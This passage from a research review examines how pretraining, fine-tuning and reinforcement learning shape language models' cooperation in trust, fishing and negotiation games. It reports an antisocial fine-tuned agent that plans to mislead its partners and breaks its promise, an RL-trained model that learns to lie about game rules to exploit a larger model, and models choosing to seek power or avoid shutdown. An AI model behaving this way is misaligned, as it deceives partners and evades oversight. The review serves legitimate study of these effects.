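The two studies' results do not necessarily conflict, although post-trained models cooperated little in one and some cooperated a great deal in the other. Affonso tested no base models, so the 71.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 could be higher or lower than its rate before post-training. The small open models also went through different post-training from the commercial ones. Both studies found that post-trained models generally did well when cooperating benefited them and varied more when it required a sacrifice.

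The length of the games could account for part of the remaining difference. Suppose that two copies of a model play each other, and each cooperates 92.8% of the time after the other cooperates and 4.5% of the time after the other defects, as Opus 4.6 did on average. If p is the chance that each cooperates in this round, the chance in the next is

0.928p + 0.045(1 − p).

Cooperation starts at 100%, falls to about 59% by round 10, and eventually settles at about 38%. The model is as likely to return cooperation at the end as at the start, but occasional defections lead to more defections, and the model rarely cooperates after one. With the rates for Gemini 3 Flash (83.6% and 0.3%), cooperation would settle at about 2%.

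This is only an illustration, because the rates pool many games and partners, and two real copies might lapse less often with each other than with a program that sometimes defects at random. But it shows how a model could look cooperative over ten rounds and uncooperative over 200. It also fits the decline with longer histories, because an agent that can see an old lapse has more chances to retaliate for it. Running the large models for 200 rounds with copies of themselves would test this.

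### Learning from approval

Some researchers have compared post-training to the social pressure on people to cooperate, since people also gain approval for helping others and lose it for letting them down. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested one prediction of this comparison, that post-training should make models better at taking another person's perspective.

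One study tested 17 open models on 192 short stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees the move or misses it. The models had to complete a sentence about where the second character would look. Post-trained models did better overall, but models with extra training in reasoning got worse at stories where the character had missed the move and the sentence described an action ("goes to get the book from") instead of a thought ("thinks the book is in"). A model that tracked the character's knowledge should handle both wordings, so the evidence that post-training improves this ability is mixed. The test also measures theory of mind rather than willingness to help.

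A second possibility is that models learn from approval what people think one should do, which may differ from what people do. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers gave each model the history of a game and measured the probability it assigned to each possible choice.

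Base models predicted people's behavior better than post-trained models in 213 of 235 comparisons. The advantage remained when both versions of a model received identical text, so it did not come from the prompt format. It did depend on having earlier rounds to predict from. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted better in 61 comparisons and base models in 32, but from the second round on, base models were better in 82 and post-trained models in 4. Post-trained models were also better at predicting one-shot games, by 57 comparisons to 14.

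Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a "normative bias". Judges prefer fair and cooperative answers, whereas people in long games also bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. Post-training would then make a model worse at predicting how people treat one another after things go wrong, which is a large part of what it could learn about depending on partners from human writing.

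However, "normative" in this argument can mean either what people approve of or what game theory recommends. The direct evidence concerns the second meaning. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The two meanings conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since most people approve of cooperating but the equilibrium is to defect. The study did not measure approval separately, so it cannot show whether post-training teaches what people approve of or what game theory recommends.

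After post-training, the small models in COOPSHIFT did not consistently play either the way people approve of or the way textbooks recommend. Their donations fell from 54% to 10%, which fits the textbook answer better. But in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the textbook answer is to claim the minimum, post-trained models claimed much more than base models, averaging 62 to 67 on the 100-point scale compared with 40.

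Predicting a person's choice is also a different task from making one's own. A model could predict that people will retaliate and still not retaliate itself. This may be why base models predicted people so well once a game had some history, yet hardly changed their own play when shown 40 rounds instead of 2. Two rounds may also have been enough to show how a partner was behaving. The studies also used different sets of models, and base models' advantage in prediction grew with size, up to models far larger than those in COOPSHIFT. Having the same models predict people's choices and play the same games would show whether post-training changes their predictions, their own play, or both.

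## What models read about people and how they cooperate

Comparing a model before and after post-training can show when its behaviour changed, but not which text changed it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed the text directly by training copies of one model on documents about why people use AI assistants. They then had the copies play games that involve trusting or cooperating with others. The copies were trained only to predict text, so none had a partner to depend on during training.

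### Four accounts of the same users

In synthetic-document fine-tuning, one model writes many documents that treat a claim as true, and another model trains on them by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that this often but not always gives a model what they consider genuine beliefs.

Kumar and colleagues started with 1,625 scenarios based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports about how people use their assistants. In one, a brand strategist asks an assistant to analyse how competitors present themselves. A model wrote an outline with a blank for the strategist's motive, then turned it into four documents:

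- **Prosocial:** the strategist wants to help a struggling cooperative of artisans.
- **Antisocial:** the strategist wants to manipulate a competitor's clients into breaking their contracts.
- **Self-advancing:** the strategist wants to earn a promotion by legitimate means.
- **Task-focused:** the strategist just wants to finish the analysis.

Each document also presents its motive as the most common one among AI users. The four sets otherwise have the same tasks, roles, formats and names. Each set contains 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words.

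The main experiments used Qwen3-32B, an open model that had already been post-trained. The researchers trained three copies on each set. Because the sets match closely, differences between the prosocial and antisocial copies probably come from the motives. Differences between either kind of copy and the original model are harder to interpret, since fine-tuning on any documents could change how a model behaves.

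### Checking what the copies had learned

The researchers first asked the copies about users' motives in three question formats. The original model endorsed the antisocial account 7% of the time, and the antisocial copies endorsed it 98% of the time. In another test, the researchers told the copies that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The copies' estimates of people's motives still differed according to the documents they had read.

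A third check examined the models' internal activity. The researchers used simple statements about cities and Spanish translations to find a direction in the original model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. Along this direction, each copy represented the claims in its own documents as more true than the claims in the other sets. Negating the claims had the opposite effect, so the copies had probably learned more than which answers to pick.

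On a five-point scale, antisocial training lowered trust in AI users from 3.7 to 1.0 and also lowered trust in people generally, from 4.0 to 1.7.

When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training tokens and ordinary web text the rest, the copies endorsed the antisocial account 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. That 1% came from about 130 different documents, each repeated about three times during a copy's training.

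The result at 1% is clearer for beliefs than for behaviour. The researchers also wrote a second antisocial set that contains as little as possible about how the assistants themselves behave. At 1%, both sets produced the same rate of endorsement, but copies trained on the first set sent a stranger $4.38 in a trust game, while copies trained on the second sent $5.41.

### Sending money to people and to a device

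In the trust game, the model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player can return some of it. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If that player returns $5, the model ends with $6 + $5 = $11 and the other player with $7.

Suppose the model sends x dollars and the other player returns a fraction r of the tripled amount. The model gains only if

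3rx > x,

which means that the other player must return more than a third. Sending money can therefore show trust, but it can also show generosity, because it benefits the other player even if nothing comes back.

Prosocial copies generally sent more than antisocial ones, with averages of $5.78 and $4.01 across 72 scenarios with different partners and records of past behaviour. The next table shows average transfers when the model could see ten of the other player's past exchanges. In some versions, a random device decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest.

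| Who decides the return, and the record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous record | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI-assistant user, generous record | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Device, generous record | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person, exploitative record | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Device, exploitative record | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial copies seem to have distrusted people's choices, especially those of AI users, rather than simply being reluctant to part with money. When the record was exploitative, they sent 8 cents if a person controlled the return and $7.19 if a device did, even though sending money to the device was a bad investment and most of the gain went to the other player. They trusted AI users less than other people even when the record was generous.

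The copies' expectations explain their choices less well. Given no record, the antisocial copies expected to get back $9.73 if they sent an unfamiliar person the full $10, a small loss. The original model expected $11.30, a small gain. Yet the antisocial copies sent $3.47 and the original model sent $1.54. The prosocial copies also sent more than the original model, so fine-tuning may have made the copies more willing to send money, regardless of how the documents described people.

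Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open post-trained model. The documents again shifted its beliefs, and prosocial copies sent an unfamiliar person $3.4, while antisocial copies sent $1.1. But the prosocial copies expected slightly less money back. Antisocial OLMo also sent more to a device with an exploitative record ($3.5) than to a person with the same record ($1.5). Prosocial OLMo sent the device even more, $6.5, whereas in Qwen the antisocial copies had sent the device more than the prosocial copies did.

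### Five agents and a lake

The researchers then used the fishing game from GovSim, an existing test of cooperation among agents. Five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and each aims to maximise its own long-term income. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the group can keep fishing at that rate.

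The table shows how many groups still had a usable stock of fish in month 12.

| Group | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Five original agents | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Four original agents and one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Four original agents and one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group in both model families. In the Qwen groups, the antisocial agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while each of the others took 10. That left about 37 tons, which grew to 73. Each agent could then take only about 7 tons without the group shrinking the stock further. These groups lasted 3.7 months on average.

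In one run, the antisocial agent, Luke, took 25 tons in the first month. When the others objected, Luke proposed a limit of 15 tons each and promised to keep to it. The others agreed, although the lake held only 70 tons by then and five catches of 15 tons would total 75. Luke then asked for 25 tons and got 24, which emptied the lake.

Even if Luke had kept his promise and taken 15 tons, only 9 would have remained, because the other four took 46 that month. The original agents had accepted a limit that the lake could not support. Better partners might have proposed a safe limit or responded more effectively to Luke's overfishing, so the 0 out of 15 partly reflects the original agents' lack of skill.

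Overfishing was bad for Luke too. Luke caught 49 tons in total, but would have caught 120 by taking 10 tons a month for a year. An agent that understood the lake and cared only about its own long-term income would have had good reason to limit its catch, as long as its partners did too.

The evidence that prosocial documents improve cooperation is much weaker. With a single prosocial agent, 14 of 15 Qwen groups stayed intact, but that agent was mostly matching the catches of four agents that already cooperated. Groups of five prosocial agents did worse than groups of five original agents in both model families. Fine-tuning may have damaged the copies' ability to play, since some answered with passages that resembled their training documents. The researchers gave all the Qwen agents in this game, including the original model, extra training to reduce such errors, but some errors remained.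 The OLMo agents did not receive this training.

### Distrust or imitation

An antisocial copy might overfish because it expects others to exploit it, or because it has started to act like the people in its documents. If distrust is the cause, reliable partners should make the copy more cooperative. In the trust game, a generous record raised the antisocial copies' transfers to a person from $3.47 to $7.26. In the fishing game, though, the antisocial agents usually kept taking more than they had promised, even after seeing their partners take 10 tons each in the first month.

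Their written plans also suggest imitation. In all 15 Qwen groups, the antisocial agent planned to mislead the others in its first month. In the run described above, Luke called the agreed limit "a tool for manipulation, not a binding contract" in his plan for the second month. Outside the games, antisocial copies chose the more Machiavellian answer to 96% of questions on a personality test, compared with 22% for the original model. They saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, but they were more willing than the original model to help with malicious ones. If they had only become suspicious of users, they should have been less willing to help with malicious requests.

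The antisocial documents also describe assistants that take part in exploitation, which could have taught the copies to misbehave. The second antisocial set was meant to test this. Agents trained on it still ruined all 15 groups, though a few of the documents in that set also described the assistants' behaviour. Kumar and colleagues also trained copies on documents about misbehaving AI from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). With one of these agents, 5 of 15 groups survived. It often took more than its share but never planned to mislead the others, and it nearly always described its own catch as cooperative. Descriptions of misbehaving AI therefore did not reproduce the effect of descriptions of exploitative people.

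The hostile tone of the antisocial documents might also have affected behavior. To test this, the researchers trained other copies on emotional stories of good and bad luck, such as a frost that spares a vineyard or kills every bud. These copies did not take on the antisocial beliefs, but those that read about bad luck sent less money in the trust game. They played the fishing game too poorly to show whether tone affects cooperation there.

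### Fine-tuning and pretraining

*Social Priors* trained its models on the documents after post-training rather than during pretraining, which is its main limitation. The only later training that could have weakened the documents' effect was the brief extra training for the fishing game. The experiments can therefore serve only as a proxy for pretraining.

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using synthetic documents for about 1% of the training text. These documents described AI systems, rather than people, behaving either well or badly in difficult situations. The researchers then gave each model a choice between a safe action and a harmful one that would, for example, help it gain power or avoid being shut down.

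Without synthetic documents, the base model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9%, and documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51%. On questions the synthetic documents did not cover, documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about misbehaving AI made no difference.

All the models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without synthetic documents. The effect of good examples in pretraining can survive post-training. But the model pretrained on bad examples now chose the harmful action less often than the model without synthetic documents. Post-training might also shrink or reverse the antisocial effects that Kumar and colleagues found.

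The models answered multiple-choice questions alone, so the results do not show whether pretraining documents about people would change how agents treat partners. Researchers could test this by adding each of the four sets of documents to a separate model's pretraining data, giving all the models the same post-training, and then having them play the trust and fishing games.

### Giving when nothing can come back

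Kumar and colleagues also tested a Dictator Game, in which the model decides how much of its money to give away, the amount given still triples, and the recipient cannot return any. The original Qwen model gave nothing. The three antisocial copies gave a person $3.02 on average, though they varied widely, and copies trained on the second antisocial set gave $9.39. Documents about exploitative users are unlikely to have taught generosity, so fine-tuning probably disrupted the original model's tendency to keep everything.

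A single word in a prompt can also change how much a model gives, without any training. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish personas. These changed its choices roughly as expected, particularly in a one-shot Dictator Game.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, investigated what such prompts change inside a model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, $100 to divide. With neither "generous" nor "selfish" in the prompt, it gave away 46.4% on average. Calling it "a generous decision maker" raised this only slightly, to 49.1%, but replacing "generous" with "selfish" cut it by more than half, to 22.1%.

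The researchers compared the model's internal activity under the two prompts using sparse autoencoders, which break the activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They selected 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the total, that differed consistently between generous and selfish prompts, even when the wording or the amount of money changed.

They then copied the values of these features from one prompt's run into the other's. This moved giving strongly towards the other prompt's level. Features that were more active in reasoning problems had the largest effect. Setting them to their "selfish" values under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of the same size. Features linked to words such as "split" and "zero" also had a much larger effect than those linked to emotions.

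Strengthening or weakening the same pattern changed behaviour in other games with no persona in the prompt. In a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. Pushing its activity in the generous direction raised this to 43.2%, and pushing it in the selfish direction lowered it to 2.8%. These changes had little effect on three number puzzles, so they did not simply raise or lower every number. But each puzzle has one right answer, which may be harder to shift than a free choice.

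The pattern may reflect a preference for equal splits more than altruism. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. When the researchers pushed the model in the generous direction, it demanded a larger minimum offer. A player who cared more about the proposer's payoff should accept less, since a rejection hurts them both. Demanding more makes sense if the push made the model favor equal splits.

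In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model does not need the recipient, and neither the persona nor the changes to its features give it a stake in the recipient's gains. Together with the fine-tuning results, this shows that text can change how a model treats others even when it does not depend on them. It does not show that human writing makes models generous by default. Llama and Qwen were both trained on a great deal of human writing, yet without a persona or extra documents, Llama gave away almost half its money and Qwen gave nothing, even though each dollar Qwen gave would have been worth three to the recipient. The models' sizes and prompts also differed, but a general explanation based on human writing would have to account for both results.

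## Training models in games where players depend on each other

Kumar and colleagues' documents changed how models treated others, but those models trained without a partner. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models by having them play social dilemmas against copies of themselves. The points a model earned determined how its weights changed, so its training depended on what its partner did. Whether the models learned to cooperate depended largely on whose points were used in training.

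### One game with two kinds of reward

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many games, and training makes it more likely to repeat choices that led to above-average rewards. One of the games in this study is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs below. The agent's points come first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
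| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With individual reward, each agent receives only its own points. Defecting is then always better, because it earns 5 instead of 3 when the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 when the partner defects. With summed reward, each agent receives the total of both players' points. Cooperating is then always better, because it earns 6 instead of 5 when the partner cooperates and 5 instead of 2 when the partner defects.

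There are also rewards in between. Suppose an agent receives its own points plus a fraction s of its partner's, where s is the stake in Tomasello and colleagues' rule. Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperative partner if

3 + 3s > 5,

which requires s to be above two thirds. It is the better reply to a defector if 5s > 1 + s, which requires s to be above only one quarter. With a stake of one half, an agent would do best to cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators. A modest stake in the partner is therefore not enough to make mutual cooperation stable in this game.

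Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even when each agent is rewarded only for its own points. Over ten rounds with a partner that starts by cooperating and then repeats the agent's last move, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points and one that always defects earns 14. But an agent can learn this only if its partner reciprocates. Early in training, neither copy of the model reciprocates reliably, and standard methods treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. Defecting then tends to score better, so both copies gradually shift towards defecting.

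### What individual reward did

Piche and colleagues used three games of ten rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they labeled the moves A and B and did not name the game in the prompt, which made it harder for the models to rely on text about it in their training data.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. The players state at the same time how many of each item they want. If their claims add up to more than is available, the software divides the items in proportion to the claims.

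Trust-and-Split adds an exchange of messages, one from each player, before the players claim shares of ten coins. Each player first gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100 points and the average is 50. The players have the winning hand equally often in the long run, so both gain if whoever has the losing hand lets the other take all the coins.

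The researchers trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with individual reward, and all of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In Split No-Comm, they claimed as much as possible of every item, even those worth less to them than to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

Piche and colleagues conclude that this training overrode the models' initial tendency to cooperate. However, the starting scores are weak evidence of such a tendency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began above the 1 point per round that mutual defection earns, but two players choosing at random would average 2.25. In the other games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from low scores to greedy play. Training on individual reward clearly made the models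 greedy, but they may not have cooperated much before it.

A model trained this way could also learn to deceive. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it seemed to have the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

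### What summed reward did

Agents trained on summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with one another, averaging 49.9 points out of a possible 50 in Trust-and-Split. But when paired with agents trained on individual reward, they averaged 17.5 points, while their greedy partners averaged 50.6.

Cooperating as intended explains only part of that loss. A player that claimed no coins with a losing hand and all ten with a winning hand would average 25 against a partner that always claimed everything. The cooperative agents scored only 17.5, so they must also have claimed too little when they had the winning hand.

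Giving coins to a greedy partner is consistent with the reward these agents were trained on, because a coin worth 10 to the partner adds 10 to the total. Summed reward is the closest of the study's methods to outcome interdependence because it gave each agent a full stake in its partner's points. The agents kept giving when they met partners that did not share, but they were still playing the game they had trained on, where giving had always been rewarded. They may have learned a habit that applies only to dividing coins.

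### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that would cooperate without letting greedy partners exploit them. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method some of them had helped develop for small neural networks. It assumes that a partner tends to choose actions that bring it high rewards, so an agent can influence its partner by making cooperation more rewarding than greed.

An action's advantage is how much better the rest of the game went after it than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to its advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage:

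credit = A + βγB(γA₁ + γ²A₂ + …)

Here A is the action's advantage for the agent and B is its advantage for the partner. A₁ is the agent's advantage one round earlier, A₂ two rounds earlier, and so on. The constant γ, which is less than 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term.

Suppose it is the second round and the agent does something generous, with an advantage of −1 for itself and +3 for its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9. If the first round went well for the agent, with an advantage of +1, the credit is

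−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.2,

so training makes the generous action more likely. If the first round's advantage was −1, the credit is about −2.2, and training makes the same action less likely. The agent learns to be generous after rounds that went well and to withhold generosity after rounds that went badly.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game, with different random seeds. The table shows average points per round. Where the two players differ, the first number is for the player named first.

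| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with a greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Greedy player with itself | 82.5 | 27.5 |

In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players are simple programs, while in Trust-and-Split they are models trained with summed or individual reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and with a program that always cooperated. Against a program that always defected, they lost the first round and then defected too.

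In the other two games, the agents lost little to greedy players but took more than their share from cooperators. They seem to have learned to cooperate only as much as a partner's behaviour required. An agent with a stake in how well its partner does would have less reason to exploit one that never retaliates.

The researchers then trained a new agent, with individual reward, to play against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent could not exploit its partner and learned to cooperate. Individual reward can therefore lead to cooperation when the partner already reciprocates, which is consistent with the ten-round calculation. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but was much less effective in the other games.

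The training was not fully reliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which lowered the average to 41.6. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. With the same settings, all three runs on OLMo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, which a company would not normally have for another company's agent.

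### Cooperation from a variety of partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate using only individual reward, with no added term. The agents were small sequence models that had never learned a language, and they played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen simple strategy. Five probabilities defined each strategy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent could tell which kind of partner it had only from the partner's moves.

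Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with one another. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple strategies, or told each agent at the start who its partner was, the agents learned to defect. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and tested two learning methods, both of which led to cooperation.

The researchers explain the result in three steps, which they tested separately. First, an agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. Second, this adaptability makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner rewards its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share of the points. A new agent learned to do this when trained against an adaptable agent whose own training had stopped. Third, when two agents that had learned extortion played each other,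 each pushed the other to cooperate more, and further training increased their cooperation further.

The variety of partners may explain why these agents cooperated when those in the previous study became greedy. Piche and colleagues also had agents play against earlier versions of themselves, but without the extra term in Advantage Alignment, every run still ended in greed. Earlier versions of one agent may be too similar to give the variety that Weis and colleagues found necessary. The games Weis and colleagues used were also ten times as long, which gives an agent more time to benefit from reciprocity.

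Weis and colleagues suggest that training with varied partners could also make large language models cooperative, since these models already adapt to what they read, but they did not test this. The cooperation they found came from mutual pressure, so there is little reason to expect it towards someone who cannot retaliate.

### When agents learn about their partners

An agent can also depend on its partner without learning much about it. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied when agents in Overcooked keep track of what their partner is good at. The agents were small recurrent networks, which carry memory from one moment to the next. They had no language pretraining, so they could not have learned about partners from human writing.

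The partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agent did not know these speeds, but it could tell its partner which of the two jobs to do. Both received the same reward for each soup, and training did not directly reward the agent for learning about its partner.

To find out what the agents' memory contained, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a partner's speeds from it. The predictions were most accurate for agents that had trained with many different partners and could choose their partners' jobs. They were much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not choose the jobs. The memory of these agents contained less information about a partner's speeds than that of agents that had trained with only one partner.

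The agents also used what they had learned, tending to give each partner the job it did faster, even if they had not met that partner in training. When the researchers swapped a partner for one with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, soup production recovered as the agent changed its instructions.

All the agents shared a reward with their partner, but they learned much about the partner only when they also had to make a decision that depended on its abilities. Similarly, training a language model with a team reward may teach it little about its teammates if it always does the same job whoever they are. However, Mon-Williams and colleagues measured what agents knew about their partners, not whether they were willing to help them.

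### Learning to cooperate from a judge's ratings

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether training on Hanabi improves a language model's play in other games. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, in two ways. Imitating games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by about 21%. Reinforcement learning on about 6,000 examples from o3's games raised its score by 156%, or 7.5 points, with the Sherlock prompt. These figures imply an increase from about 4.8 points to 12.3, which put it about 3 points behind o4-mini.

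During reinforcement learning, the small model's reward came from another language model's ratings, from −1 to 1, of the possible moves in recorded games. There was no live partner, so the reward depended on that model's judgment of good teamwork rather than on whether a teammate understood a hint or the team finished with a good score.

The researchers then tried the fine-tuned model in a different cooperative game. Ten copies of the model each choose a whole number, and the sum must match a hidden target within 50 rounds. The players cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 61% to 73% in one set of 200 games and from 60.5% to 71.5% in another.

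This is good evidence that some skill carried over to another game, but the skill may not be specific to cooperation. The fine-tuned model's accuracy also rose by 6.4 percentage points on a test of following events through very long texts, and keeping track of earlier guesses and feedback would help in the guessing game. The improvement in that game also does not show that the model became more willing to help, because its players succeed or fail together, as they do in Hanabi.

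In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) based rewards on the results of games in which players have to coordinate with teammates and work out who has which hidden role. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised Qwen3-4B's win rate against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, from 33% to 81% in three games it had trained on. The improvement partly carried over to three games it had not trained on, where its win rate rose from 39% to 54%. Because a player can win such games by cooperating with its teammates and outwitting everyone else, a higher win rate does not show whether the model became more helpful or better at strategy.

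### What developers disclose

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot trained a released model to direct other agents. A main agent learns to divide a task among subagents that work at the same time. The subagents are earlier saved versions of a model, and their weights stay fixed.

Moonshot fixed the subagents because it is hard to know who deserves credit for a team's result. A correct final answer can include poor work by some subagents, and a wrong one can include good work. The main agent's reward has three parts:

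reward = λ₁ × subagents created + λ₂ × subtasks finished + quality of the result

The first part discourages the main agent from doing everything itself, which it otherwise tended to do. The second discourages it from creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that only the result counted by the end.

Moonshot also measured time by the slowest subagent in each group. If the main agent takes one step to assign work and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31 steps, not 53. The main agent could therefore save time by dividing work evenly.

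This training involves interdependence in only one direction, because the main agent does better when its subagents do good work, while the subagents receive no reward and do not learn. The training rewards choosing useful tasks for others, which does not necessarily make a model willing to give something up for them. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, Moonshot used the same method for its later K2.6 model, which can direct up to 300 subagents.

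Researchers have also begun to train the main agent and its subagents together. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), they share weights and learn from the same attempts. Each subagent's reward depends on how much its report contributed, so a useful report can earn credit even if the team fails. Where a report's value is unclear, the subagent learns from the team's result. The subagents in K2.5, by contrast, did not learn directly from how useful they were to another agent.

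Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed research papers and company documents published up to 4 May 2026 and found Kimi to be the clearest public example of this kind of training. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how agents work in parallel in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but neither had disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning to teach its models to coordinate.

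Kimi K2.5 has trained in situations where agents depend on each other, at least in its role as main agent. Base models have not, and the material that Zhang reviewed does not settle whether the GPT and Claude models have.

This uncertainty affects how to interpret some of the most striking cases of helping. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round of a game, and Claude Fable 5 helped a scripted partner at a loss to itself. If Anthropic trained either model in teams with a shared reward, that could partly explain its behavior. Otherwise, the explanation must lie in the text it learned from or in other parts of its post-training.

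### How to test whether helping carries over

None of these studies tested whether training with a partner makes a model more willing to help outside the trained game. Piche and colleagues changed the opponents but kept the same games, as did Weis and colleagues. Mon-Williams and colleagues introduced new partners in the same kitchens. Only Ramesh and colleagues and He and colleagues reported results from new games, and they measured success rather than willingness to help.

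A decisive test would give copies of one model the same amount of training on similar tasks under four conditions, varying separately whether the agents need each other and whether they share a score. In a kitchen game, each cook would have either a complete workspace or only part of one, and the cooks would be scored either jointly or separately. The group with complete workspaces and separate scores would show the effect of practice alone.

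The researchers would then put every copy into unrelated situations where helping means giving something up and the recipient cannot return the favor. One could be a Dictator Game. In another, an agent that the copy will never meet again could ask it for information, and answering would take time the copy needs for its own work. The copies should also answer questions about the payoffs, as in Malenfant's experiment, so that the researchers can tell generosity from a misunderstanding of the game. A separate coordination game would measure skill.

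If sharing a score makes models care more about others in general, copies trained with a joint score should give more in these situations, even if they never needed their partner during training. If the effect depends on needing a partner, the copies from the divided kitchens should give more than the others. If training improves only skill, the copies from the divided kitchens might do better in the coordination game but give no more than the others.

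The main comparison should be between the trained copies, because fine-tuning can, for unrelated reasons, change how much a model gives, as it seems to have done in Kumar and colleagues' Dictator Game. Each condition would also need several training runs, since results can vary between runs. Starting some runs from a base model would help separate the effects of the new training from those of earlier post-training.

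A small version of this test can be cheap. In a public example from Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), training agents to communicate takes about five hours on two graphics processors and costs roughly $50.
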